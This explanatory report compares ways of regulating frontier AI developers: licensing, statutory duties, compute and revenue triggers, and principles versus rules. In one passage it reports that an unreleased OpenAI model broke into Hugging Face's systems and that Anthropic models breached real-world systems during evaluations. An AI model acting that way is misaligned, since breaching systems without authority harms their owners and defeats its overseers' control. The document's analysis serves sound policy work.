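# Regulating frontier AI development: a principles-based regulator, licensing and statutory duties compared

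## What is being regulated, and the three main designs

Frontier AI regulation is the law and government power that applies to companies building the most capable AI models. It deals mainly with severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Governments can regulate in three main ways. They can set up a regulator that holds developers to broad principles, forbid developers to train or release a model without a license, or write duties into statute and punish breaches. Real regimes often combine these designs.

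A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models in existence. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, summarize a contract and answer questions about virology. This definition follows the one in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AI companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and AGORA has archived in full. The frontier moves as the best models improve, and a model that was on it in 2024 is now far behind. Statutes need something easier to measure, so most use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

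A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading examples. A law firm that pays for access to a model is not a frontier developer, and neither is a start-up that builds an app on top of one.

### Development and use

Rules on development govern how a developer trains a model, tests it, protects it from theft and decides whether to release it. Rules on use apply to whoever uses the model, and many of them are older than AI. A bank that turns down borrowers because of their race breaks discrimination law whether a clerk or a model made the decision.

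For years the British government wanted only rules on use. In 2022 it wrote that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", and it left the job to existing regulators. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces that policy through four prime ministers and cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng as a proponent of the same view. The view is appealing because the same model can tutor a child or draft a scam email, the harm happens when somebody uses it, and a medical or financial regulator already knows what harm looks like in its own field. Ministers added in 2023 that acting against the underlying models would be premature and could stifle innovation.

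Ritchie and colleagues, who favor a principles-based regulator for frontier developers, argue that the developer knows more about the model than its customers do and has more control over it. Suppose a model gives real help to someone trying to grow a pathogen. The developer can remove the relevant material from the training data, teach the model to refuse such requests, and cut off customers, while a hospital that uses the model for paperwork can do none of these things. The person trying to grow the pathogen is already breaking the law, and another rule on use is unlikely to deter them.

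Their second argument, which they call more speculative, is about concentration. If thousands of products run on a handful of models, a fault in one model reaches many products at once. Governments supervise the largest banks directly for much the same reason.

In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic then said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations. No customer was using these models, so a regime that applies only once there is a product and a user would have had nothing to regulate. This argument seems harder to answer than either of the 2025 arguments.

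Governments can regulate both how a product is developed and how it is used, though supporters of use-only rules sometimes talk as if they had to choose. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it, a doctor must prescribe it properly, and the patient may not sell it on. Aircraft makers have to meet design standards, airlines have to maintain the planes, and pilots have to fly them competently. Ritchie and colleagues treat this as the normal arrangement, and it is common. But the comparison is less helpful for frontier models, because they have no stated purpose. A drug company proves safety for a stated condition at a stated dose, and it is much less clear what an AI developer would have to prove.

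Ritchie and colleagues take two other objections more seriously. One is that rules on developers could slow economic growth. They reply that most of the gain from AI will come from people using it, so reducing developers' paperwork would add little growth. The other is that a mid-sized market like the UK may lose the companies it tries to regulate. They concede that the European Union, with its larger market, has a better chance of making companies adapt. They propose that the UK build on what developers have already agreed to do.

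### What the companies promised

The Seoul commitments set out most of what developers have agreed to do. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu. The number later reached 20, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses severe risks and what it will do at set levels of danger. The company would name thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and check how close its models were getting. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

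That promise is strong on paper, but each company chose its own thresholds, with government input only "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed if they gave public reasons, and nobody could fine them for breaking their word. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety. He welcomed the deal but said it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

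Anthropic's record since then is the best documented. The company published the first safety framework of this kind, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. Version 2.2 (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or release models capable of causing a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in force from February 24, 2026, no longer has that language.

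Anthropic's main reason, given in the new text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards and the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. So Anthropic split the policy into what it will do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. It does not commit to following the second part unilaterally. Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, keeps the separate chapter of industry-wide recommendations.

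In its announcement of the February change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available before such trials finish. The company also complained of slow government action and a political climate hostile to regulation, and noted that the research institute RAND had judged the highest grade of security for model files "currently not possible".

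Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, are fairly forgiving in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* about whether Anthropic broke a promise. They note that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them, and that the company has not weakened any protection already in place. They also think the old design was flawed because crossing a threshold triggered expensive measures or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Even so, they think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. The blogger thezvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and reports that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments and that some of them concluded no lab's safety promises are worth anything.

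Who is right may not matter much to a government, because on either account the commitment lasted only until Anthropic decided that it could not keep it alone. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided whose safety arguments were adequate. Williams and Freund say that, by this logic, the company should be pushing harder for regulation than it does.

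OpenAI loosened its framework earlier, in April 2025, when it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, disclose the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI said it needed to be able to respond to changes among its competitors, which is close to the reason Anthropic gave ten months later. Fortune (2025) also reported criticism that the update made testing whether models could spread disinformation voluntary rather than mandatory. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and with a new model possibly at the critical threshold for cyber capabilities, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, applying tougher safeguards and holding back its largest planned run of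 reinforcement learning, a late stage of training.

There is less evidence against Google. In July 2026 ARI, a US advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, claimed in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments" over the previous two years. It gave no example for any of them. The claim is consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about themselves, but for Google it comes without specifics.

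Voluntary restraint has had some value. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had stopped general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. No law required the pause, and Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier. But nothing obliges Anthropic to continue the pause, or any rival to join it. The company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. The essay also outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development.

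Governments have still continued to obtain voluntary commitments from AI companies. In August 2026 the White House and the main AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the public would not see the framework for the time being. On September 29 six companies signed an accord with President Trump, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes as voluntary. The companies agreed to install internal controls on their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

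California and the European Union now require developers to have a safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a separate document to show how their practices line up with those laws.

### The three designs on release day

The difference between the designs is easiest to see when a developer wants to release a model. Suppose a company has a model ready and plans to release it next Monday.

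With a principles-based regulator, the company can go ahead on Monday without anyone's approval, but it must be able to show that it met the principles. Ritchie and colleagues suggest three: do not impose intolerable risks on society, prevent theft of the model, and give relevant information to regulators, customers and users. The company decides how to meet them, which is awkward because no list tells it beforehand how much testing is enough. The regulator's staff may already have been asking about the model for months, and if they find the testing insufficient, they can demand more or start enforcement.

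Under licensing, a company cannot release a model until the authority approves it. The company applies, submits its evidence and waits, so a slow decision delays the release. Officials may approve the release, refuse it, or allow it on conditions, such as limiting access to vetted customers, and they can revoke the license later. A stricter version requires the license before training begins. According to CSIS, OpenAI publicly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023.

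Under statutory duties, the company decides whether to release a model. Its lawyers check that it has published its safety framework and met the statute's other requirements, but no official has to review the model before release. If it later emerges that the company skipped a duty or lied about its tests, the government can take it to court.

Lawyers call action before an activity goes ahead *ex ante* and action after a breach or harm *ex post*. Licensing is the clearest ex ante design. Statutory duties are enforced ex post, even when they require something before release, such as publishing a document. A principles-based regulator can act both ex ante and ex post. In a 2023 debate, the British MP Damian Collins argued for acting early, saying that companies should have to show that their systems are safe and that it should not be left only to users to show that they have suffered.

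The argument for ex ante control of frontier models is that some harms are too large for a fine or a lawsuit to put right. But someone then has to judge a model before any harm occurs, on the evidence available. Anthropic, with full access to its own models, could not say whether they had crossed its biological threshold. An outside official would have the same inconclusive tests and probably less time.

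### Which design is in force where

As of December 2026, statutory duties are the most common design. California's duties have applied since January 2026, New York's begin in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. The EU AI Act also imposes duties, and a code of practice spells them out. Neither the EU nor the United States has a licensing statute for frontier models, although ARI describes the US government's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026 as de facto licensing. The principles-based regulator that Ritchie and colleagues want for Britain remains a proposal. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models but does not regulate them.

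## Which developers and models are covered

Whichever design a government chooses, it has to decide who must comply. The law's duties apply once a company or model meets a set condition, which lawyers call a trigger. A trigger for frontier AI can be based on the compute used in training, the company's size or spending, the model's measured capability, or a combination of these.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, directs the officials who review its definitions to aim for tests that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). As a trigger, training compute is fairly simple, and developers can plan it in advance, but outsiders find it harder to check because developers often keep the figure to themselves. It also measures a model's cost better than its danger.

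### The compute lines

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Such a model is classed as having systemic risk, and its developer has the heaviest duties. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* describes these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal test is therefore capability, and compute only creates a presumption. A developer above the threshold can contest the classification. The European Commission can also designate a model below it, based on factors such as the number of parameters, the training data and the number of registered users, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

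The EU also has a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. Besides this much training compute, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require that the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP therefore does not qualify, and neither does a tool that only transcribes speech.

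American legislators have settled on a threshold of 10^26, ten times the EU's main threshold. California uses it, and so does the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act before that act took effect. Illinois uses it too, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The same figure appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced that summer. Congress had not passed any federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

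The American texts define a frontier model as any general-purpose model above a numerical threshold, regardless of how well it performs or how dangerous it is. The developer's location makes little difference. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means every major frontier developer in the world.

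### Working out a model's compute

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers that it chooses before it starts:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula includes only those.

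For a model with 10^12 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over both the European and the American thresholds. With 10^11 active parameters and the same data, the total falls to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still over the EU threshold but only about an eighth of the American one. The formula also matches the Commission's example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

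The formula covers only the main training run, but the laws also count other compute. California and New York include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*. The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For the larger model in the example, that threshold is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which few customers could afford.

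Some questions about how to count training compute are still unsettled. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, ask whether a developer should count a stretch of training twice if the run fails and restarts from an earlier point. They also ask how to count compute if a model keeps learning after release, since running it would then be a kind of training. States could answer these questions differently, and a developer could choose the method that keeps its model just under the threshold.

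### Where compute misleads

Even an exact count of training compute can be a poor guide to what a model can do. The clearest case is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The smaller model in the example could be a distilled version of the larger, and the California definition would cover only the larger.

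New York's RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it in December 2025, applied to distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). The amended version has no such clause. The EU's guidelines count the original model's compute toward the distilled model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This seems the better approach, at least where the small model's developer knows how much compute went into the large one.

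Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because it can add a lot of capability for relatively little compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that it had trained by this method to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below 10^26 FLOP. The American laws do count reinforcement learning, but observers in 2025 put all the training after the main run at only 10 to 20 percent of the total. At 20 percent, the smaller model in the example would reach only 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

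Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they use more compute to answer a question. None of these thresholds counts that compute, so a developer can offer a more capable system without changing the model's legal status. A developer can also run dozens of small models together on one task, and each may be below the thresholds.

As training costs fall, a fixed compute threshold can end up covering many unremarkable models while missing some dangerous ones. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. If that continued, in about four and a half years a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model using 10^25 FLOP, and the California definition would not cover it. Compute is also getting cheaper, so more developers will cross the threshold. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26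 FLOP now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Ritchie and colleagues propose a moving threshold for Britain, which would cover models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. If the largest model had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and it would rise when somebody trained a bigger one. This would keep the regime on the frontier without a vote every few years to update it. But a model doesn't become safer because a rival has trained a larger one, so the problem of capable small models remains. Developers would also need to know how much compute their rivals had used, and the regulator would probably have to collect the figures and announce the threshold.

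### Measuring capability directly

The law could test for dangerous capability directly instead of using compute as a stand-in. Anthropic suggests in its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), a set of proposals for governments, that this may make sense later, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of using a model's dangerous capabilities to decide whether the law covers its developer. Dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and researchers disagree about which ones matter and how to test for them. Anthropic had trouble deciding whether its own models had crossed a biological threshold, which suggests that they are right about this. A company would also have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brought it under the law, and the public depends heavily on developers to find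 them.

Under a capability test, developers also cannot know before training begins whether a model will be covered. The test makes more sense as a backstop to a compute threshold, as in the EU, where officials can use it to add a model that falls below the threshold.

### Adding the size of the company

Most American texts combine a compute threshold with a financial one. In California, anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer and has some duties. A frontier developer is "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it in response to opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*. New York's test was originally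 based on a developer's spending on compute, but the state has since switched to California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. A developer enters the lowest by training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. For a "very large frontier developer", the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below, and only those in the top tier must hire an independent verification organization, a licensed private assessor. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, required $50 million in revenue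 even for the lowest tier, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Anthropic's proposed framework has a single tier, which would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The company has since shared a draft bill based on the framework with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

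A start-up with rich investors and no product can train a very powerful model without any revenue. In California it would escape the duties on large developers, and under the FRONTIER Act it would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. Anthropic's version would cover it in full because of the word "or". Revenue is a reasonable sign that a company can afford to comply, but it says little about how dangerous the company's models are.

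### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan go further and would base coverage on a developer's spending instead of on its models. Their sample text covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. "Covered" research means work toward models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, so spending on software for reading X-rays would not count. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration.

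The triggers give quite different results for four invented developers:

| Developer | EU systemic-risk class | California | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic framework | Ball and Ramakrishnan sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab: 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, $20 billion yearly AI revenue, $15 billion yearly AI spending | Yes | Large developer | Very large developer | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with no product: 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $2 billion yearly AI spending | Only once it puts a model on the market | Frontier developer, not large | Lowest tier | Yes | Yes |
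| Technology group: 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, $1 billion yearly AI revenue, $3 billion yearly AI spending | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Efficient lab: 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, $200 million yearly AI revenue, $400 million yearly AI spending | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Ball and Ramakrishnan see stability as one advantage of regulating companies rather than models. The companies at the frontier and their budgets change more slowly than the models do, and a legislator can follow a budget more easily than a new training method. American law already regulates banks and insurers largely as companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory.

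Their approach would also cover dangers that don't come from any single model. For example, a developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign government, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Nobody would have to define a "new model", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine existing ones. Instead, a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found in any of its models.

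A company could try to stay under $1 billion by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators have long experience of treating such subsidiaries as one company, and that the split would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. This seems right, and California and the FRONTIER Act already count a company's affiliates together with it.

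Under-coverage is harder to answer. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, a trigger based on spending will not cover the efficient lab in the table. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, though they think the biggest developers would still need rules of their own. California's legislature also acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

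They also accept a compromise in which a model-based trigger imposes company-wide duties. SB 53 partly does this, since a large developer's safety framework must address internal governance and the security of unreleased models. But the framework applies only to the company's frontier models, so a distilled model below the threshold can still fall outside it.

### Who can change the thresholds

All of these numbers will become outdated, so it matters who can change them. The European Commission has the most freedom to do so. It can amend the 10^25 figure or add benchmarks by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that avoids reopening the AI Act. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10^25.

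In California, only the legislature can change the definitions. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust them by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Department of Technology now makes yearly recommendations. Public comments for its first report closed on June 1, 2026, and the report is due by January 1, 2027, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. New York's AI office can also recommend changes to the law in yearly reports that begin in 2028.

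The definition in a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would be even slower to change. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition to replace the bill's 10^26 threshold, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under Anthropic's proposed framework, the government would review the criteria at least once a year.

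The FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce to review the thresholds at least every two years. Changes could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, which is a long time in this industry. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but such advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute. Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

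## How specific the requirements should be: principles and rules

Once legislators have decided which developers to cover, they have to decide how specific the requirements should be. A principle states the result required and leaves the method to the developer, while a rule states the exact conduct required. In traffic law, a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle, and a limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule. Most requirements fall somewhere between the two.

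### One requirement at four levels

Testing for dangerous capabilities is a good example because experts agree that developers should do it but know much less about how. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 98 percent of 51 experts agreed that developers should run such tests. Four versions of the requirement follow. The first two are close to wording the chapter suggests, and the details in the last two are invented.

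1. A developer must use adequate methods to find out what its models can do.
2. Before releasing a model, a developer must test it for dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It must involve independent testers and use the results in deciding whether to release.
3. A developer must run those tests at least 30 days before release and every three months afterward. The testers must have a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, along with the tools a capable attacker would use. The developer must send the full results to the regulator.
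4. A developer must put a named set of 500 virology questions to the model, ten times each, with fixed prompts and tools. If the model gets more than 60 percent right, the developer may not release it.

Under the first version, a developer can use the best test available and switch to a better one next week. But the developer cannot be sure when it has done enough, and a regulator who suspects sloppy work has to argue about the meaning of "adequate". Under the fourth version, an official could check compliance in an afternoon.

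The fourth version could also be badly wrong. Anthropic's quick biology tests were inconclusive, and if legislators had written them into law, the rule would have blocked the company's models without anyone knowing whether they were dangerous.

A fixed test can also miss a real danger. Testers use prompts, tools and extra training to draw out what a model can do, a process researchers call elicitation. Schuett and colleagues point out that the best elicitation method can differ sharply between models, and that a developer's own staff usually know most about their models. A test that relies on prompts that worked well on last year's model may underestimate what this year's can do.

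### Clear, usable and well aimed

Administrative lawyers have argued about this trade-off for decades. Diver's 1983 article *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* identifies three qualities of a well-drafted rule. A rule is transparent if its words have a well-defined meaning that everyone concerned accepts, accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without too much effort, and congruent if it produces the behavior the policymaker wanted.

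Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. American regulations at the time grounded commercial pilots on their 60th birthday. This rule was transparent, but it grounded many pilots who could have flown safely and may have left some unsafe younger ones flying. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" fits the aim of safety more closely, but people will interpret it in very different ways. Tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors might separate safe pilots from unsafe ones quite accurately, but they would be hard to use.

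Adding exceptions raises the same problem. If regulators let especially fit 60-year-old pilots keep flying, they have to define "fit". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, and a weightlifting and running test is clear but has little to do with flying. Listing the factors that make a risk unreasonable helps only a little unless the regulator also explains how much each one counts. The second version of the testing requirement has this weakness, since it lists what a developer must consider but leaves open how bad a result has to be before release becomes unacceptable.

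The 10^26 FLOP threshold in American laws is much like the age-60 rule: quite transparent, but only roughly congruent.

Diver also warns against judging a rule by its wording alone. If everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the vague version would be as clear as the exact one. "Adequate testing" could acquire a settled meaning in the same way once a regulator had judged a few dozen releases, but until then developers would have to guess what it required.

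### When a rule pays for itself

Diver would choose the wording with the greatest net benefit to society. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, is more definite about the costs. Kaplow's "standard" is roughly a principle. Officials decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, but they decide what a standard requires afterward, when they judge what somebody did. A rule therefore costs more to write, and a standard costs more each time someone has to predict or decide what it requires, so the choice depends a good deal on how often the law will apply.

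Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a detailed testing rule costs $12 million a year to write and keep current, and judging a release under a principle costs $0.5 million more than judging it under the rule. The rule breaks even when

number of releases a year = $12 million ÷ $0.5 million = 24

With more than 24 releases a year the rule is cheaper, and with fewer the principle is.

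The break-even point depends on which costs are counted. If uncertainty also costs developers $0.3 million per release in lawyers and precautionary testing, the difference rises to $0.8 million and the rule breaks even at 15 releases instead of 24. If the technology changes so fast that keeping the rule current doubles the total cost to $24 million, the break-even point on the original figures is 48. Five developers that each released four models a year would make 20 releases, enough for the rule to break even only if the extra legal and testing costs are included. The case for rules gets stronger as the law covers more models.

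This arithmetic leaves out mistakes. If a rule that saves on legal work lets through one model that helps to cause a catastrophe, the savings are irrelevant. Kaplow does discuss how rules can cover too much or too little, and he treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate question from when its content is decided. Diver's medical tables and the age-60 limit are both rules, though the tables are far more complex.

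Because there are few frontier developers, what the largest ones do will influence what the regulator considers adequate under a principle. A developer therefore has a reason to test lightly and keep expectations low. A fixed rule removes this incentive, although developers can still lobby officials while they write it.

### What principles depend on

Principles also need the right people and institutions to interpret and apply them. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) distinguishes four forms of the approach, drawing mainly on the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator. Regulation is formally principles-based if the rulebook contains principles, and substantively so if the regulator and companies work in a principles-based way. The full form has both features. In the polycentric form, people other than the regulator and the companies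 also help to interpret the principles.

A jurisdiction can easily have either the formal or the substantive kind of principles-based regulation without the other. British Columbia rewrote its securities law around principles in 2004 but never brought the new law into force. Its securities commission changed its approach anyway, so the province had the substantive kind without the formal kind. The reverse could happen with an AI statute that required "adequate testing" if no government body had the staff to ask what a developer had tested.

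Black finds seven paradoxes in the approach:

- **Interpretation:** Principles make a regulator's aims clearer to some people and harder to interpret for others, especially lawyers.
- **Communication:** A principle can express the purpose of a requirement and still get in the way of communication between regulator and company.
- **Compliance:** Companies are free to find new ways to comply, but may play safe because they do not know what officials will accept.
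- **Enforcement:** Regulators gain flexibility too, but can settle into cautious interpretations, particularly if politicians do not support tough action.
- **Internal management:** Compliance departments get more room to act and may be overloaded. They benefit only if they were strong to begin with.
- **Ethics:** Principles can encourage an ethical culture, but companies also have to treat compliance as a matter of managing risk, which can stifle that culture.
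- **Trust:** The approach can build trust between regulator and company, but it hardly works unless some trust already exists.

Trust looks like the hardest of these for frontier AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened their safety frameworks, so a regulator would have good reason to check their assurances. It could still use principles, but it would need to inspect developers' work closely.

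Black thinks detailed rules do not avoid many of these problems. The best arrangement, in this view, is tiered, with detailed rules beneath the principles in some areas and principles to catch companies that exploit gaps in the rules. The Financial Services Authority's handbook still ran to several thousand pages after some pruning. Two years later, Black (2010) wrote in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* that the financial crisis had badly damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation and that detailed rules had not done much better.

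### Choosing requirement by requirement

If a regime needs both, someone has to decide which requirements should be principles and which should be rules. Schuett and colleagues offer a method for doing this. (Anderljung, one of the authors, later co-wrote the proposal for a British principles-based regulator.) They first work out how specific a requirement should be at most, using four questions:

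- How well does anyone understand the risk?
- Is it clear what conduct would reduce it?
- How much does legal certainty matter?
- How far do companies' incentives match the aim of the regulation?

Requirements should generally be broad when risks are poorly understood and remedies are uncertain, and more detailed when there is a strong need for certainty. Where companies' interests conflict with the public's, officials should either specify what companies must do or closely monitor how they apply the principle.

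The next step is to decide whether the legislature, the regulator, or a body that writes voluntary technical standards should supply the detail. The choice depends on which has the expertise, how often the requirement will need updating and how quickly each body can update it, whose incentives fit the public aim, and whether the delegating body can supervise the one doing the work. Requirements normally become more specific from statute to regulation to technical standard. For example, a statute might demand adequate security, and a technical standard might describe the access controls.

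Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023:

| Practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Rather broad, though a statute could be at least as specific as the Seoul commitments | Developers, with the regulator overseeing their policies |
| Dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Rather broad, even in technical standards | Mainly developers |
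| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Mainly the regulator, with advice from companies and civil society |
| Security, including protection of model files | In the middle | Regulator and standards bodies, drawing on national security experts |
| Channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws, broader for flaws in the AI itself | Regulator for software flaws; standards bodies and companies for more of the rest |
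| Labels that identify AI-generated material | Rather specific where existing standards fit, broader for new problems such as AI agents | Standards bodies, with close oversight and companies' expertise |
| Research on AI risks | Fairly broad, but more specific on access for outside researchers | Government for priorities; companies, academics and civil society for methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite broad | Standards bodies set targets, and developers choose techniques |
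| Checks on training data | Quite broad | Standards bodies may suggest practices but should not be relied on to find the problems |

The paper acknowledges substantial uncertainty about exactly how specific the requirements for many of these practices should be. Reporting requirements can be specific because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. The science of testing, however, is immature, and neither officials nor standards bodies know enough to prescribe the methods.

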